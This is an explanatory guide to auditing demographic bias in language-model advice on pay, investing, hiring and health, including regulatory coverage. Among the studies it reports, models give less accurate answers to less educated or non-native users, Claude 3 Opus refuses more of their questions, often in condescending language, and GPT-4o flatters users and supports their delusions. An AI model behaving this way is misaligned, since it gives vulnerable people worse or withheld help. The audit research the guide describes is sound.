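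The total is also hard to interpret, because it adds a monthly flow of income to a stock of wealth, and savings are normally part of wealth.

Measures of the text also give conflicting results. A keyword count showed that men and women received advice on much the same topics, but a model grader's assessments showed that the advice steered women towards cautious saving and men towards investing and starting businesses. The paired answers scored 0.44 on a common measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1. That score means little without a comparison between two answers to the same man, which might differ just as much.

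### Averages that hide opposing gaps

Mahajan's results also differ between rural and urban users. Among rural users, the median man started with 6,000 rupees more than the median woman, but among urban users the median woman started with 9,000 rupees more than the median man. Combining the two groups would hide much of both gaps.

Gaps in salary advice can also cancel out when averaged. If a model recommends salaries $3,000 lower for women than for men in engineering and $3,000 higher in nursing, the average gap is zero, even though women and men get different advice in both jobs. Averaging the absolute gaps gives $3,000, but chance inflates this average. If no job has a true gap and each estimate has a standard error of $1,000, the average absolute gap will still be about $800. Reporting the gap for each type of job separately avoids both problems.

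An average can also change because it covers a different set of users. When Mahajan added the user's home district, men's pre-advice lead fell from 60.1% to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it has no geographic information, but age could also explain the fall. The users without a district ranged from 18 to 70, while the number of answers shows that those with a district were all the same age, apparently 25. Among 25-year-olds without a district, the median gap was already zero, so the fall may come largely from leaving out older users, to whom the model assigned far more wealth.

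### Combinations of race, gender and caste

An audit that tests race and gender separately can miss bias against a group defined by both. Suppose a model's average ratings are 70 for white men, 64 for Black men, 72 for white women and 78 for Black women. Black and white applicants both average 71, so the racial gap is zero, although Black men score six points lower than white men.

Researchers have found similar patterns in hiring. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Earlier, Haim and colleagues found the worst results for names associated with Black women. The studies used different tasks, and together they show that an auditor cannot assume which combination of race and gender will do worst.

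A small gender gap within a disadvantaged group can also mislead. In Mahajan's data, the median man in the General category, which covers castes without special legal protection, had 25,000 rupees more after advice than the median woman. Among the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded, the gap was only 5,000 rupees. But average resources in that group were 114,000 rupees below those in the General category. The gender gap was smaller partly because the model assigned so little to both men and women.

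More groups require more data. The test for a combined effect compares two gaps:

(Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men).

With equal numbers in the four groups, this has twice the standard error of the overall racial gap, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many answers. The impact ratio has another problem because it compares every group with whichever did best. If an unbiased model answers yes half the time and an auditor collects 100 independent answers for each of eight groups, the highest rate will average about 57% and the lowest about 43% by chance alone, a ratio of 0.75. The model would typically fail the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 answers per group, the ratio would be about 0.91.

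### Where error rates work

Error rates suit questions that have a right answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country. They recorded each answer as correct, incorrect or refused, and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography. Because the right answer doesn't depend on the user, a lower score for one group means that group got worse service.

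On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the user had little schooling or was not a native English speaker. The largest drop came when both were true. On the science questions, where all three did much better, Claude's accuracy still fell significantly for less educated users, but GPT-4's fell only slightly, possibly by chance.

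Adding a biography does not by itself explain the drops, because Claude did better than its baseline for some highly educated users, including a man from the US and a man and a woman from China. It did worse for equally educated users from Iran. An average for "foreign users" would partly cancel the Chinese users' gains against the Iranian users' losses.

The models are now old, and the researchers warn that the generated biographies may be caricatures, which would exaggerate the effect. The method is still useful because much advice depends on facts. An auditor can ask how much notice a landlord must give, or whether two medicines are safe together, and compare error rates without deciding what ideal advice would be.

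### Counting refusals

Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. On some topics, including nuclear power and anatomy, Claude refused less educated users from Iran or Russia but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

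Leaving out refusals can hide an accuracy gap between groups. Suppose each of two groups asks 1,000 questions. The model refuses 36 questions from the first group and answers 800 correctly. For the second group, it refuses 110 and answers 740 correctly. Accuracy across all questions is 80% for the first group and 74% for the second, but accuracy across answered questions is 83% for both.

Answers that software can't read cause the same problem. In the hiring audit, Mixtral 8x7B failed to give a usable rating 26% of the time, and the failure rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for white ones. The average of the remaining ratings would be biased if the missing applications were weaker or stronger than the rest. An auditor should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each group. Declining to guess a drug dose may be the safest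 answer, but the model should decline equally often for every group when the question is the same.

### Choosing a metric

| Type of advice | Main metric | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| An amount, such as a salary to request | average gap in dollars and as a percentage | the gap for each type of job, and how often the model gave no figure |
| Yes or no without an agreed right answer, such as whether to see a doctor for mild symptoms | difference in percentage points | both groups' rates, and which way the answers changed |
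| Factual questions about law, medicine or benefits | error rates by group | refusals, counted separately |
| Urgent medical advice that doctors have checked | false negative rate by group | false positive rate |
| A probability, such as the chance of winning a claim | calibration in each group, if outcomes are known | the gap in stated probability between counterfactual pairs |
| Investment advice | gap in the share of money for each type of investment, with the same wealth and income stated in every request | the effect on savings under a stated rate of return |
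| Selecting job applicants | gap in selection rates between counterfactual pairs, at the cutoff the employer will use | impact ratio among real applicants |
| Advice in prose | difference in the share of answers that contain each recommendation | the same comparison between repeated answers to one person |

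## Whether audit results hold in real use

Suppose an audit finds that a model recommends a salary $5,000 higher for Greg than for Emily. This result holds for real men and women only if the app they use behaves like the version the auditor tested, their questions resemble the auditor's, and the model answers a recognisable test as it would an ordinary request. The gap affects pay only if people also act on the advice.

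### Standard bias tests and ordinary tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compares standard bias tests, which it calls "trick tests", with tasks people might really give a model. One trick test asks who "she" refers to in "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." A biased model does better when the pronoun is "he". Another test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with a male or female word.

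For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. They wrote 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 jobs, and the researchers used the pronouns to class each text as being about a man or a woman. If *m* and *f* are the shares of texts about men and women for a given job, the three scores are

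- neutrality: the average of |*m* − *f*| across jobs;
- skew: the average of *m* − *f*;
- stereotype: the average of the share that fits the stereotype for the job minus the share that contradicts it.

If 90% of the stories about nurses feature a girl and 90% of those about engineers feature a boy, the skew is zero, but the other two scores are both 0.8.

The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on every trick test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three scores on each of three tasks), fewer than the three expected from choosing a model at random. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern.

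The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and seven models are too few to estimate one well. Even if the observed correlation were zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.75 to 0.75. The models are also old, and the study covers only gender and jobs. It still gives auditors good reason not to assume that standard tests predict behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they never do. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so an audit of bedtime stories would be a poor guide to salary advice, even if its requests were natural.

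There seems to be no direct replication on current models, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini would have received opposite verdicts on bias against the same groups, depending on whether the test asked it to make decisions or complete sentences. Psychological questionnaires also failed to predict how models behave.

### The app and the programming interface

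Most auditors use an API, a programming interface that lets software send requests directly to a model. Most people instead use an app, which may add hidden instructions, stored memories, web searches and safety filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app. They submitted each question to both within seconds and repeated the process five times.

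Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app. Repeated answers to the same question matched in correctness 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the app, so an instability floor measured through the API may be too low for the app.

One of the nine tests was BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% through the API and 90.8% in the app, while GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% in the app. An auditor would have ranked GPT-5.4 Thinking higher using the API and GPT-5.3 Instant higher using the app. But the test used only 200 questions, so the models differed by about three questions through the API and six in the app, and chance may explain the reversal. The companies also don't confirm that the app and the API run exactly the same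 model.

#### System instructions and reasoning

Auditors may not be able to reproduce an app's answers by copying its settings into the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulating versions of the companies' system prompts. The average size of the gap between app and API, regardless of direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4, although the prompts did make the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's. The public versions may be incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could explain more of the gap.

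Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning had no significant effect on the BBQ scores of the four models tested. Reasoning can matter more in other tasks, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit. An auditor should therefore test the reasoning setting that most users have, which may be the default because many users never change it.

#### Memory, web search and long conversations

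Wang and colleagues turned off memory, turned off web search where they could, and asked every question in a new chat. Their comparison therefore leaves out some of the biggest differences between a test and a product.

The most realistic test of memory is in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), in which real users put set questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Their answers could differ from those that a model with no memory of the user gave to the same questions. This shows that personalisation affects answers, but not that it favours one group. OpenAI's earlier study of names did find a difference between groups, which was larger when the name was in ChatGPT's memory.

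The evidence on web search concerns shopping. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared the websites behind product recommendations in the app and the API. The app and the API had no website in common for 60.9% of ChatGPT's pairs of answers and 43.4% of Gemini's. There is no good evidence yet on whether web search makes salary recommendations more or less biased. Current pay data could reduce bias if it works like the numerical anchors in written cases, but bias could increase if the model searches for different things for Emily and Greg.

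In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which a simulated user described delusions or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 showed slightly more in the app. An auditor could not have corrected the API results with a single adjustment, because they overstated harmful behaviour in the app for GPT-4o and understated it for GPT-5.

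In the app, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. A test with one question and one answer would miss this difference. The behaviour of one API model also reversed within two months, although its name had not changed.

None of these studies compared the API and the app on how much their advice differs between groups. The app could be less accurate than the API and still treat groups alike. The studies show that auditors can't assume API results hold in the app, but not whether API audits overstate or understate bias.

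### What counterfactual pairs leave out

Even if an audit copied the app perfectly, Emily and Greg would still write the same words, while real women and men may not. A model can then give real women and men different advice because of their wording, without responding to gender at all.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults each write a short description of their finances, a short question about spending and another about investing. After quality checks, 952 people remained. Only 34% of the financial descriptions included a dollar amount. Many users evidently give a model much less information than a typical audit case does.

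The team then turned the advice into money by simulating working lives. In one example, the simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 in savings. Each year of the simulation has five steps:

1. Record the person's age, job, income and savings.
2. Draw a request at random from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replace the figures in it with the simulated person's.
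3. Send it to GPT-5.2, which answers in up to 200 words.
4. Have a second model turn the answer into amounts. Here the person spends $44,378 and saves $17,845, of which $12,445 goes into diversified share funds and $5,400 into safer assets.
5. Draw the next year's pay, employment and market returns at random, then start again.

The team compared groups by running the simulation with requests from one group at a time. They kept pay, job losses and market returns the same in every run, so only the requests and the answers could cause a difference.

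| Whose requests | Compared with | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −$60,000 (4.1%) | 2.94 percentage points less of their wealth in shares |
| People with at least one wrong answer on a five-question financial literacy test | People with none | −$46,000 (4.1%) | 1.64 percentage points less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | −$100,000 (5.7%) | advice to save less |

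An audit of race and gender would have missed the largest of these gaps, which is between people with and without experience of AI.

#### Separating the label from the request

The team next measured how much of the gender difference came from the model's response to gender itself. They took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

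change in share of wealth in diversified funds = *β*<sub>D</sub> × (a woman wrote it) + *β*<sub>S</sub> × (the label says "woman") + an adjustment for age, income and employment.

The estimates were −0.96 percentage points a year for wording (*β*<sub>D</sub>) and −0.54 for the label (*β*<sub>S</sub>), a total of −1.50 split about two to one. Vereckey applies this split to the lifetime wealth gap, but Choukhmane and colleagues warn against doing so because the split describes advice in a single year and depends on a label that the writers had not used.

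The results for race show more clearly what pairs can miss. Adding "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommendation by 0.03 points, which is no detectable effect. But requests written by Black respondents led to 0.66 points more in diversified funds than those written by white respondents, and requests from Asian respondents led to 0.65 points less. A counterfactual audit with race labels would have found nothing. (A less obvious cue, such as a name or dialect, might have had an effect where the label did not.)

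No user could spot the effect of the gender label, because the recommended share of wealth in stocks typically varied by 6.5 points when the team sent the same request five times, about twelve times the label's effect. To calculate the lifetime figures, the team assumed that people follow the advice every year for nearly four decades and never ask a follow-up question. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra showed a similar general pattern of advice.

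### Advice after an earlier conversation

A user's earlier conversation can also affect advice. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They placed each conversation before questions about symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politics and pay, then compared the answers across the users' demographic groups.

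In some subjects, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Across thousands of conversations, even small differences can be statistically significant, so that share doesn't show how large the differences were. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, which are the easiest to sway. The racial results are hard to separate from geography because the vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa.

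*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated much of this test with three other models and measured the size of the gaps. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. But the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The salaries the models recommended varied mainly with the topic of the earlier conversation. They were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about job hunting. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions, perhaps because the models were responding mainly to the topic.

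### Whether a gap caused by wording is bias

Choukhmane and colleagues call the part of the gap that comes from people's requests "demand" and the part that comes from the label "supply". One could argue that a company is responsible only for supply, because a model should answer the question it receives. If Emily mentions $8,000 of credit-card debt and Greg asks about crypto, she should hear more about paying off debt, and the model would be worse if it gave them the same answer.

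But this argument works only when the difference in wording conveys a relevant fact. A conversation about pets made models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor for the same symptoms, a change that had no medical justification. People in Europe and the Americas talk to chatbots about animals more often than people elsewhere, so this error can affect regions unevenly even when the model has no information about where a user lives.

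Missing information is a harder case. If men more often state that they can tolerate losses, a model may recommend more shares to them and fewer to women who never mentioned risk. The advice fits each request, but a good human adviser would have asked the women about risk before answering, and a chatbot could do the same. Having every user fill in one standard form would remove the part of the gap that comes from how people write, but it would also miss some worries that people express only in their own words.

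An auditor can separate these cases by rewriting real requests in two ways. The first version keeps every fact and changes only the style or the unrelated topic. If the advice changes, the model is reacting to something irrelevant, and the auditor should count any resulting gap between groups as bias. The second version adds the missing facts. If that closes the gap, the product should ask users for them. The remaining difference reflects what people want or need and is not by itself evidence of bias.

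### Whether people follow biased recommendations

The most direct evidence on whether biased recommendations change decisions comes from a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The experiment had 528 people screen résumés with help from simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of a particular race. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. According to *BiasLab*, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates when they worked without AI.

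The 90% figure is a maximum, not an average, and the participants were choosing between strangers. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on human review to remove bias. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests one reason review fails. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports, and they corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. People may leave biased salary recommendations uncorrected for the same reason, since checking a salary also takes work.

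Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the matching software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

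These recruiters were professionals who viewed about 106 CVs per job, with names and genders hidden, so they had the time and means to depart from the software's suggestions. They also chose when to look at the suggestions, often based on how hard the job seemed, so the types of job may explain part of the difference. The software only ranked candidates, whereas a chatbot can give reasons for its advice.

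None of these studies gave people biased advice about their own pay, health or savings. That matters because men and women may follow advice to different degrees. Suppose both would have asked for $115,000 without advice, and the model recommends $130,000 to men and $125,000 to women. If everyone moves 60% of the way to the recommendation, men ask for $124,000 and women for $121,000. If men still move 60% of the way but women move 80%, women ask for $123,000, and the $5,000 gap in advice becomes a $1,000 gap in requests.

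### Checking an audit against real use

1. Repeat part of the audit in the app. Use new accounts with default settings, and send the same requests through the API at the same time. At the rate that Wang and colleagues allowed themselves, 150 questions every three hours, 500 pairs take about 20 hours. The terms of service may forbid automated use, so the auditor may need the company's permission or people to type the requests. The auditor should test the difference between the two gaps directly. If the gap is $5,000 through the API (standard error $300) and $3,800 in the app (standard error $900), the difference is $1,200, with an interval from about −$660 to $3,060. That is too imprecise to show whether the app is less biased.

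2. Collect requests from users. Ask several hundred people from each group to write their own question about a defined decision, and record their group separately. Then remove any statement of identity and add labels at random, as in the financial study. This gives one estimate for the label and another for the way people write.

3. Test real conversations. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes instructions for having a model rewrite a conversation without identity markers while preserving the facts needed for the task. Identity stays in where it is directly relevant, as with medical risk factors. A fresh copy of the model answers the new version, and the auditor compares the two answers. The auditor should also send the original conversation again, to measure ordinary variation, and have people check that the rewriting did not remove a relevant fact.

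4. Run a field trial. Assign consenting users at random to the current product or to a corrected one, and record what they do, such as the salary they request. This avoids knowingly giving anyone worse advice than they would already get. Such trials need many people. If requested salaries have a standard deviation of $15,000 among people in comparable jobs, an 80% chance of detecting a $3,000 reduction in the gender gap takes about 3,100 users, and detecting a $1,000 reduction takes about 28,000.

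If these checks and the original audit find gaps in the same direction and of similar size, the auditor can reasonably claim that the result holds in ordinary use. If the findings differ, the auditor should claim a gap only for the conditions in which it appeared.

Privacy is the main obstacle to the third and fourth steps. Conversations about illness, debt or a dispute with an employer can identify a person even after software removes the name. Kaya and Bogers could study Jobindex's records partly because Kaya works there, an advantage outside auditors lack. A company could instead run the auditor's code on its own records and release only group averages, leaving out small groups. The auditor would then have to trust the company's choice of records.

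Many chat records also lack the user's race or gender. Guessing them from names or writing style creates new sensitive data, and wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. If two groups are the same size and 10% of each is misclassified as the other, a true gap of $5,000 appears as $4,000. Asking users is more accurate, but those who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse. To audit how a chatbot's memory affects its advice, volunteers can ask their own chatbot a set question and send back only the answer and their group, so the auditor doesn't need to see their past conversations.

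## Reporting an audit and judging one

Other people can check an audit only if its report lets them repeat the test or recalculate the results. For an audit of salary advice, the report should include the following:

| Item | What to give | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and dates | exact model version, app or API, temperature, reasoning setting, system prompt, days of the test | another version or setting may give different answers |
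| Full prompts | every wording, including instructions on the form of the answer | one added phrase can change the advice |
| Names and other cues | the complete list and its source | a name also suggests age and class |
| Cases and runs | the number of each, given separately | extra runs of ten cases give no information about other cases |
| Instability floor | the share of repeat runs in which the answer changed, for each group | ordinary inconsistency can look like bias |
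| Planned comparisons | a dated list from before the first run, and the total number of tests | an auditor who ran 100 tests could report only the five that came out significant |
| Results for each cue and answer format | separate gaps, each with a confidence interval | an average can hide a reversal |
| Smallest detectable difference | an amount in dollars | "no gap" may only mean that the audit was too small |
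| Raw answers | everything the model wrote, including refusals | readers can check the scoring and try another analysis |

The report should also explain how the auditor turned the answers into numbers. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, the 2024 audit of ChatGPT, the oldest version wrote more than 100 characters in 64% of its answers to employees, although the prompt asked for only a dollar figure. Some of these answers gave a range. The researchers averaged the dollar amounts in each answer and excluded answers that had none. An auditor who took the top of each range would have reported higher salaries from the same text.

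Raw answers also help when figures in a report conflict. In the same paper, the average rise in recommended salary between the oldest and newest versions is $20,197 in the text but $34,028 in a table. The larger figure is probably right, because the table is consistent with the paper's other tables, but anyone with the raw answers could calculate the rise directly.

### Why a result expires

The researchers tested four versions of ChatGPT on 29 and 30 June 2024. Each prompt asked for an opening figure for salary negotiations between Google and a recent graduate about to join the company. The researchers made 7,600 prompts by combining 50 options for university, 19 for degree subject, four for pronouns and two for who was asking (the employee or the employer). They sent each prompt to each version 13 times, for a total of 395,200 requests.

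All four versions recommended more to employees with he/him pronouns than to those with she/her pronouns, by about $1,000 on average. The result was less stable when the employer asked. GPT-4 then favoured men by only $132, and GPT-4o favoured women by $551, though neither gap was significant under the audit's strict test. Many of the differences between universities and degree subjects also changed from version to version.

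The model version affected the recommended figure far more than the pronouns did. GPT-4o recommended about $30,000 more to employees than the newer of the two GPT-3.5 versions. At the time, ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 after roughly ten questions in three hours, so a user who repeated the same request later could get a much lower figure.

The audit's results therefore apply only to the four model versions tested in June 2024. The oldest had disappeared from the ChatGPT app by then, and OpenAI has since replaced the others. The researchers declined to certify these versions as biased or unbiased. This was sensible, because they had asked about only one job at one company, and there is no correct opening offer to compare the answers with.

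A company can keep its audit results current by rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a default setting. This can be inexpensive. The 2024 audit cost $107.60 in API fees, or about one dollar for every 3,700 answers.

### Checking the $120,000 claim

In July 2025, The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* reported that ChatGPT's o3 model, given otherwise identical requests, had told a woman to ask for a salary of $280,000 and a man to ask for $400,000. Ivan Yamshchikov supplied the screenshots. He is a co-author of the study, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov, Eremenko and Yamshchikov).

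The paper's salary experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B, but not o3. The $120,000 gap is therefore a separate example, and the paper's statistics cannot support it.

One pair of answers is weak evidence on its own. Suppose o3's salary recommendations for this job had a standard deviation of $50,000 and did not depend on who asked. The man would still get at least $120,000 more than the woman in about 4.5% of pairs. Someone who tried ten pairs would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one such gap, and the article does not mention how many pairs the researchers tried.

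In the experiment's short prompt, the user stated an identity, such as "I am a female", and asked what salary to request as a junior or senior "Specialist" in one of five fields in Denver. The Next Web described user profiles with the same education and experience, but the prompt didn't mention education and indicated experience only with "junior" or "senior". Real users may tell a model more, which could shrink the gap in suggested salaries.

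Besides sex, the labels covered four ethnic groups and three types of migrant, and some requests had no label. With 30 runs of each combination, each model gave 3,000 answers at the main temperature setting, 600 of them to users labelled male or female.

The researchers then compared labels within each category. Each job had one comparison between men and women, six between ethnic groups and three between types of migrant. Across ten jobs and four models, that made 400 comparisons, of which 111 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the labels clearly affected the salaries. But only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women. The total doesn't show how many of those 40 were significant, so readers have to look in the paper's charts.

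Recommended salaries for a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee" differed significantly in 35 of 40 tests. The researchers built these two users from the labels that had received the highest and lowest salary recommendations, so the comparison shows an extreme case. The users also differ in sex, ethnicity and migration status at once, and a model may treat "refugee" as a sign of fewer local qualifications than "expatriate".

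The Next Web also wrote that the models responded differently to men and women "across the board", including on career choices and goal-setting. The paper tested neither, but it does include two experiments with exam questions. In one, the model played a man, a woman or a member of another group, and its accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons, or 2 after correction for multiple tests. In the other, the models marked a user's answers, and every significant difference favoured women, whose answers the models accepted more often even when those answers were wrong.

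The paper supports the narrower claim that four models sometimes recommended lower salaries to users who said they were women. Born and colleagues' later and much larger audit is better evidence that models recommend lower salaries to women, but even its largest average gap was under $16,000. The headline was right about the direction of the gap for the models in that audit, but the $120,000 example is misleading about its size.

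### Which laws require an audit

New York City, Colorado and the European Union have the best-known laws on biased AI decisions. None of these laws requires a bias audit of the ordinary advice a chatbot gives users about their own salary, health or money.

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the kind of audit that researchers do, but only for hiring and promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), an employer may use software that substantially helps it assess candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

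New York City's AI hiring law may cover an employer that has a chatbot score applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. It does not cover a job seeker who asks ChatGPT what salary to request.

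An audit can meet the legal minimum and still omit most of the items in the table above. The law sets no passing score or standard of statistical significance. It does not require the employer to stop using the tool after a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching yielded 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it.

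The audits were often poor. Some auditors used invented test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the scores. Such an audit provides no evidence about the hiring tool. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition rules out.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the law leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *n* known members of a group applied, *s* of them passed, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

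*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50% of men pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true rate for women could be from 30% to 63%. Under worst-case limits calculated this way, 70% of the published ratios could have been below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because it assigns every unknown applicant to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

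Enforcement was weak for the first two years. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies' published audits. The city had already checked these audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

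The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. It is too early to know whether the audits have improved.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Neither law is in force as of December 2026, so compliance cannot yet be measured.

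The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, explain its role after an unfavourable decision and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The sections that set out these duties do not require a bias audit or prescribe a fairness metric.

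The law also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions or make recommendations, provided that nobody markets or intends them for use in such decisions and their terms of use forbid it. This exclusion would probably cover a general chatbot that advises Emily on her salary, but it would not cover an employer's chatbot that recommends what to pay her.

One provision could still help auditors. Developers must keep records of version numbers and changes for at least three years, and a person who receives an unfavourable decision can ask which version of the tool the company used. An auditor could then test that version, if the developer still has it.

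The attorney general must finish the detailed rules by 1 January, and they were still in draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses have only an informal promise of leniency. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

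#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing whether people can repay loans and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Developers of systems for these uses must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no fairness metric or threshold, and developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

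Salary advice from a general chatbot is not on the list. Medical advice is less clear, because a company that sells a chatbot for emergency triage has given it a high-risk purpose, but a general chatbot may answer the same question without having been given such a purpose.

The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to check which date applies to their product. Either way, the duties are too new to have a compliance record like New York's.

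### Who carries out the audit

Auditors with the most access usually have the least independence.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | real conversations, every setting, unreleased versions | low, since it chooses what to test and publish | whether it has left out tests or groups |
| A hired auditor | whatever the client provides | depends on the contract | who chose the data, and who can block publication |
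| Outside researchers | the public app or API | usually high | whether they tested what people use |

OpenAI's study of users' names had the advantage of drawing on real ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders could not have obtained these, so readers have to trust the company's account of them. Anyone could repeat the 2024 salary audit while the models remained available, but the researchers had to invent the user.

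Hired auditors could in principle combine access with independence. New York City disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, who helped to develop, use or distribute the tool, or who has a direct financial interest in either company. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors, and the company under audit can choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who often reports bad results may find it harder to win clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

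A contract can reduce this pressure. The client should pay the same fee whatever the result, and the auditor should choose the cases and have the right to publish. The client can still ask the auditor to remove personal data or trade secrets, but the auditor should note any removal in the report.

Outside researchers can also have commercial interests. Yamshchikov, for example, founded Pleias, a company that trains language models for regulated industries. This does not make the salary study wrong, but readers should know about it, just as they should know who funded any audit.

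### Questions for judging an audit

1. Which model version did the auditor test, when, and do people still use it?
2. Do the requests resemble what users write?
3. Do the two requests differ only in the cue, and could the cue suggest anything besides the group?
4. How many cases, names and runs support the figure?
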